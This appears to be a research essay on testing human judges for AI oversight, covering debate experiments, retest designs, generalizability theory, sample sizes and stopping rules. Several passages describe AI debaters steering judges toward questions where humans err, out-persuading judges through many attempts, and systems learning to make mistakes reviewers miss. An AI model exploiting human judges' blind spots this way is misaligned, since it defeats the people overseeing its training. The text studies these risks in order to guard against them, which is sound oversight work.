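Irving and Askell proposed starting with experiments in which people play both the AI debaters and the judge, because the language models of 2019 could not hold a real debate. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" method from research on computer interfaces, in which a person secretly plays the machine, but here the substitution would not be hidden. Current models can debate, but AISI still recommends human stand-ins for methods that models can't yet carry out.

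Irving and Askell want a test question to meet nine criteria, the last two only if possible:

1. The experimenter knows the right answer.
2. The wrong answer is plausible.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete proof would not fit into the debate.
5. The judge can check some facts.
6. Nothing in a debater's manner gives away a lie.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics.
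8. The question touches on a known bias.
9. The question resembles what people would really ask an AI.

Some of these criteria conflict. The experimenter must know the answer, but it can't be obvious. Experts make knowledgeable debaters, but many have little practice at lying, and beating a debater who lies badly is weak evidence of the judge's ability.

Irving and Askell tried a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One debater lies. Both can mark and describe areas of the picture, and each can reveal one pixel at the end. In informal play the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. The game meets most of the criteria, but the judge can ruin it by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since a human liar struggles to invent them that quickly. The game also has little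 resemblance to any question a developer needs answered. A debate between experts in theoretical computer science was more realistic, but the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar.

The hardest conflict in designing these experiments is between using questions with known answers and using realistic questions about values. Researchers need right answers to measure judges' ability, but if developers had right answers about values, they could train on them directly and wouldn't need judges.

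Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) offers a partial way around this, using tasks at which specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail. The specialists supply the answer, and the experimenter checks whether other people can reach it with an AI's help. This could work for medicine or law, but specialists can't supply the right answer to how much honesty to give up for comfort.

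A study of values has to measure accuracy on some questions and stability on others. If the same people answer both sets, researchers can check whether those who answer more accurately also give more stable answers.

### One study in detail

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on people's comparisons of replies about health, money and family conflict. Before collecting the full dataset, it recruits 200 people and asks each of them the same 60 base questions. A week later, they answer 30 of these again:

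| Base questions | A week later | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 value questions | Repeated exactly | How often people match their own answers |
| 15 value questions | Repeated in new words | How much wording changes answers |
| 15 known-answer questions | Not repeated | Accuracy |
| 15 more value questions | Not repeated | How well a model trained on the other answers predicts these |

Each person gives 90 answers, which makes 18,000 in all.

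The known-answer questions should cover the same subjects as the other questions and look like them. In some, the longer or more confident reply should be the wrong one, to test whether length or tone misleads people. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of each answer, to learn whether people know when they are guessing.

People would change some answers within a week even if the wording stayed the same, so the researchers have to subtract those changes to isolate the effect of rewording. If 80% of answers match when questions are repeated and 73% match when they are reworded, the wording accounts for 7 percentage points. Half of the participants see one set of 15 questions repeated and the other set reworded, and the rest see the reverse, so that differences between the sets don't bias the comparison. Several readers should first confirm that the two wordings mean the same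 thing. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording, so the effect may be modest.

The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves that answer under different conditions. In one version of the study, one half must think for at least 30 seconds before each answer, while the other half goes at its own pace. In another, one half watches a sad film before the first session only, and the researchers check whether the halves still differ a week later. Because the split is random, a clear difference between the halves is good evidence that the extra time or the film caused it.

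The study would miss small effects. If people average 70% on the known-answer questions, and the spread in their true accuracy is about 10 points, the difference in accuracy between the halves has a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin is 14 points for the difference in the share choosing one reply on a single value question. The researchers could detect a 5-point shift in opinion caused by a film only by combining many questions, and they would need to predict the direction of each shift in advance.

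Some people won't come back for the second session, so the developer should recruit perhaps 250 to end up with 200. If careless people are more likely to drop out, the measured retest agreement will be too high. To check for this, the developer should compare the first-session answers of those who returned with the answers of those who didn't.

### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of answers among its sources. To apply it here, score an answer 1 if the person picks the more cautious of two replies and 0 otherwise. Each answer is then a sum:

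answer = overall average + person + question + person × question + occasion

The person term represents someone's general lean towards caution. The question term represents how widely caution appeals on a given question, from few people to nearly everyone. The person × question interaction covers someone who is cautious about medicines but not about money. The last term includes slips, passing moods and everything else that changes from one week to the next.

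Suppose people pick the cautious reply half of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researchers can divide it up by counting how often pairs of answers match, because half of the mismatch rate equals the variance that the two answers don't share:

| Two answers from | Match | Variance not shared | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person and question, a week apart | 82% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
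| Different people, same question | 68% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| The same person, different questions | 54% | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Two people's answers to the same question have only the question in common, so the variance they share, 0.09, is due to the question. One person's answers to different questions have only the person in common, so the variance they share, 0.02, is due to the person. When one person answers the same question twice, the two answers share 0.16, which combines the effects of the question, the person and their interaction. The interaction therefore accounts for 0.16 − 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.05. The remaining 0.09 of the variance comes from the occasion.

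Questions and occasions thus each contribute 36% of the variance, the interaction 20%, and persons 8%. Persons and the interaction together make up the stable differences between people, which include persistent disagreement but also any mistake that someone makes both times. Without the second session, the researchers could not separate the interaction from slips and would see only their combined 56%.

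Two sessions are too few to show how much occasions differ in general. If a medical scandal breaks between them, for example, everyone may become more cautious. The researchers would see the average response change, but they couldn't tell how often such shifts happen.

### How many comparisons

In the three-day retest of ten people, participants matched their own earlier choices in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error is

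margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share that match and n is the number of comparisons. With p = 0.68 and n = 75, the margin is about 11 points. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,090 independent comparisons, because a margin five times smaller takes more than 25 times as much data.

The study above has 3,000 exact repeats (200 people with 15 each), which seems more than enough. But repeats from the same person are not independent. Someone careless will fail to match on many questions, so their fifteenth repeat adds less information than the first repeat from somebody new. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if everyone is equally consistent and rises as people differ more. The required number of comparisons grows by a factor of

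1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of repeats per person. With m = 15:

| ρ | Independent comparisons that 3,000 repeats are worth | Margin at 68% | People needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1.7 points | 140 |
| 0.05 | 1,765 | 2.2 points | 237 |
| 0.10 | 1,250 | 2.6 points | 335 |
| 0.20 | 789 | 3.3 points | 530 |

If half of the people slip 5% of the time and the other half 35%, ρ is about 0.16. Retest agreement varied widely in the kidney experiments, which suggests that differences this large are realistic. A developer who wants a 2-point margin should therefore plan for several hundred people.

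### More people or more questions

These margins apply only to the questions in the study. To generalize to other questions, the researchers also have to account for chance in which questions they picked. Suppose typical retest agreement varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two halves of the sample repeat different sets of questions, so the study has 30 exactly repeated questions in total. At ρ = 0.10, the margin for questions in general is about 4.4 points, and recruiting more people could not reduce it below 3.6.

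Spreading the work over more questions reduces the margin of error. If the developer divides the 200 people into eight groups of 25 and gives each group its own 60 questions, the study has 240 exactly repeated questions and the margin falls to about 2.9 points. However, the developer learns less about how people divide on any one question. For a question that splits people evenly, the margin is 7 points with 200 answers and 20 points with 25.

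The reverse problem arises when a few people answer many questions. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate the emojis that eight language models chose to sum up each of 290 sentences. A conventional analysis found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models significant. An analysis that treated the three raters as a sample of all possible raters found none significant, and removing one rater changed the winning model in two of three cases.

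They summarise this with a generalizability coefficient, G, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far a ranking of the models would hold up with other raters and sentences. In simplified notation, where V is the variance from each source:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × rater) / raters + V(model × sentence) / sentences + V(rest) / (raters × sentences)]

Adding sentences shrinks only the last two terms. The term for disagreement between raters about which model is better shrinks only with more raters. The study's G was 0.34, and Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences would raise it to the usual threshold of 0.8. They calculate that with 290 sentences, reaching that threshold would take 27 raters.

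Even 27 raters are probably too few. That figure appears to assume that the whole spread in the models' average scores reflects real differences between the models, but the published variances imply that rater disagreement alone would typically produce a larger spread than the one observed. Far fewer raters are needed when they share a standard. In essay marking, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a G of 0.81 with two human raters and two writing tasks.

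The best balance between the number of questions and the number of people answering each one also depends on what the developer wants to measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that, in every dataset they tried, 1,000 answers or fewer could be enough to compare AI models reliably on at least one measure. This almost always took more than ten people per question, whereas three to five is common. But they treated a person's answers to different questions as independent.

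Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption. They simulated one AI model that matched people's answers and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, and counted how many human answers a test needed to tell the two apart. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments for toxicity. When the simulation accounted for these batches, a measure based on majority verdicts needed 2,500 answers instead of 500, though one rater per comment was still best. For a measure based on the full spread of opinion, in a dataset of conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tried.

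A developer who needs only the majority's answer may do better by asking more questions, while one who wants to know how people are divided needs many people to answer each question.

### Does good judgement carry over to new subjects?

Irving and Askell hope researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project did with forecasters. Superjudges would help with value questions only if their skill carries over from questions where researchers can measure it. Expertise often doesn't carry over between fields, but Irving and Askell suggest that the ability to evaluate an argument might.

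Researchers could give the same people known-answer questions in several fields, such as medicine, law and personal finance, and check whether those who do well in one field also do well in the others. Fifteen questions per field would be too few. If average accuracy were 70% and true ability had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, scores on two sets of 15 questions testing the same skill would correlate at only about 0.43. A correlation of 0.30 between medicine and law scores would then imply a correlation of about 0.70 between the underlying skills. Ranking individuals reliably would take about 80 questions per field, enough for scores on two sets of that size to correlate at 0.8.

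A test of this kind can't show directly that the skill extends to values. But researchers can check whether people who did well in all the fields change their answers to value questions less than others do, both when the questions are reworded and after hearing good arguments on both sides. If their answers are no more stable than other people's, the developer has little reason to give them more say on values.

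### Does it hold against skilled persuasion?

A judge who can spot the flaws in an average argument may still be misled by the most persuasive of a thousand. Researchers could test this by having AI debaters write 1, 4, 16 or 64 versions of each argument and showing judges the version that a model of earlier judges rates most persuasive. Both sides of the debate would get the same number of attempts, and the questions would have known answers so that researchers could check the judges' accuracy.

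If judges' accuracy stays level or rises, honest debaters gain at least as much from the extra attempts as liars do. If it falls from 75% to 71%, 67% and then 63%, it drops 4 points with each fourfold increase in attempts. At that rate, judges would do little better than guess at 4,096 attempts, and training can involve a much larger search than that.

Debaters can also influence which questions people have to answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, explores a form of debate that would be safe if people were wrong on no more than a small share of questions, even if nobody knew which ones. One debater could overrule the human answers on up to that share of questions, and a claim would win only if its argument survived. But the error rate depends on which questions people are asked. They might be wrong on 2% of the questions they normally meet, but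 an AI trained to win might steer debates towards those questions, and the judges would then be wrong nearly every time. Researchers therefore need to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters raise.

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers can estimate the error rate by having teams with more expertise and time redo a sample of the questions, as one reply to the post suggests. If the teams check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. This method would not reveal mistakes that the teams share with the original judges.

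### Does filtering change the trained model?

Researchers could train three versions of the same reward model to test whether removing inconsistent people's answers improves it, a question Ghafouri and colleagues leave open. One version would learn from all the answers, one from only the answers of people who passed the consistency checks, and one from a random sample of all the answers, the same size as the filtered set. Without the random sample, researchers couldn't separate the effect of better answers from that of fewer answers.

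Researchers should train each version several times with different random starting points, because two runs on identical data can behave differently. They should then compare the versions on known-answer questions and value questions kept out of training, and report separately how well each version predicts the answers of people who failed the checks. If the filtered model is more accurate on facts but much worse at predicting those people's consistent value choices, the filter has removed a point of view.

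The last step is to train AI systems against the three reward models and have new respondents compare the systems' replies. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 independent comparisons.

The 200-person study has only 60 base questions, far too few to train these models. InstructGPT, by comparison, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Developers would therefore have to build the checks into ordinary data collection. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the checks require items repeated across sessions, equivalent items in different words, and a random order of presentation. The dataset must also record who gave each answer, which some public datasets don't do.

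### Results that should stop reliance on the model

The developer should write down the stopping rules before seeing the results, when it has less reason to explain away bad ones. These would be reasonable:

| Result | What the developer should not do |
|---|---|
| People match their own answers no more often than chance on some kind of question | Train on those answers |
| Most people pick different replies under two equivalent wordings | Treat either majority as people's preference |
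| Most people are wrong on some kind of known-answer question | Rely on a larger vote |
| The majority reverses when people have more time | Use the quick answers |
| Accuracy keeps falling as persuaders improve | Train a system against these judges |
| Filtered and unfiltered models make different choices, and nobody can show which is right | Let either model decide such cases alone |

The list excludes large, stable differences between people because they are not measurement failures. The developer still has to choose how to combine or separate the different views.

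Chance will trigger some of these rules. If a developer tests 30 reworded questions at the usual 5% level, one or two will look significant even if wording has no effect. The developer should test those questions again with new people before acting on the results.

An inconclusive result should also count as a reason to stop. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a generalizability coefficient for the safety scores of five AI models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). The estimate was 0.25, but the interval ran from 0 (useless) to 0.88 (very good). The paper concludes that such a result can't support basing deployment decisions on a single safety score. The same reasoning applies to human judges. If their measured accuracy is 60%, plus or minus 12 points, the developer doesn't know whether a majority vote would help or harm.

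Perhaps no dataset would pass all of these tests, but failing some need not mean abandoning the whole model. Irving and Askell call giving up on some questions "our most powerful intervention", meaning that developers can prevent an AI system from appearing to answer questions that people can't judge. A model could still choose between two explanations of a tax form while leaving disputes about end-of-life care to the people involved.

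### Cost, and the gap between laboratory and training

The full study would be expensive for an academic group but cheap for a developer. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per comparison, 18,000 answers would cost between $18,000 and $180,000. Irving and Askell think that aligning a very capable system could take millions of short interactions with people. The study would add less than 2% to even one million interactions. The tests of persuasion and filtering would cost more because they involve training AI systems, so a developer could wait to run them until the answers had passed the cheaper checks.

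The more serious objection is that good results in a study may not carry over to training. Participants who know that researchers are watching may take more care than someone who has already made hundreds of comparisons that week. AISI warns that people who audit AI systems may similarly stop paying attention if nearly everything they see is fine, and so miss the rare failure.

Irving and Askell reply that developers have more control than most social scientists because they can change the real working conditions to match the study. For example, if people judged well in sessions of 60 questions with 30 seconds for each, the developer can run the real work that way. They also expect comparisons between methods to carry over better than absolute figures. A finding that one form of debate beats another may still hold for future AI systems, even if the accuracy of both changes.

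That reply covers differences in how people work, but the questions change too. Besides the errors that training hides from reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike human ones and may offer arguments people can't evaluate. Known-answer questions built around typical human mistakes would not test for these problems. The researchers should base some questions on errors earlier AI systems made, and replace them after each round of training.

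For the same reason, a developer can't rely on a single study done before training, but it can keep hiding known-answer questions and repeats among the real ones for as long as it uses people's answers. Suppose 50 of each day's 1,000 comparisons are hidden known-answer questions. If respondents' accuracy on these fell from 80% to 70%, the developer would need about 140 independent checks, or roughly three days' worth, to have a good chance of noticing. Planted failures also give auditors something to find, which may help them stay alert. If accuracy dropped just after a new version of the AI system arrived, that would suggest the system had learned to produce mistakes that people miss, and the developer should stop training on their answers until it knows why.
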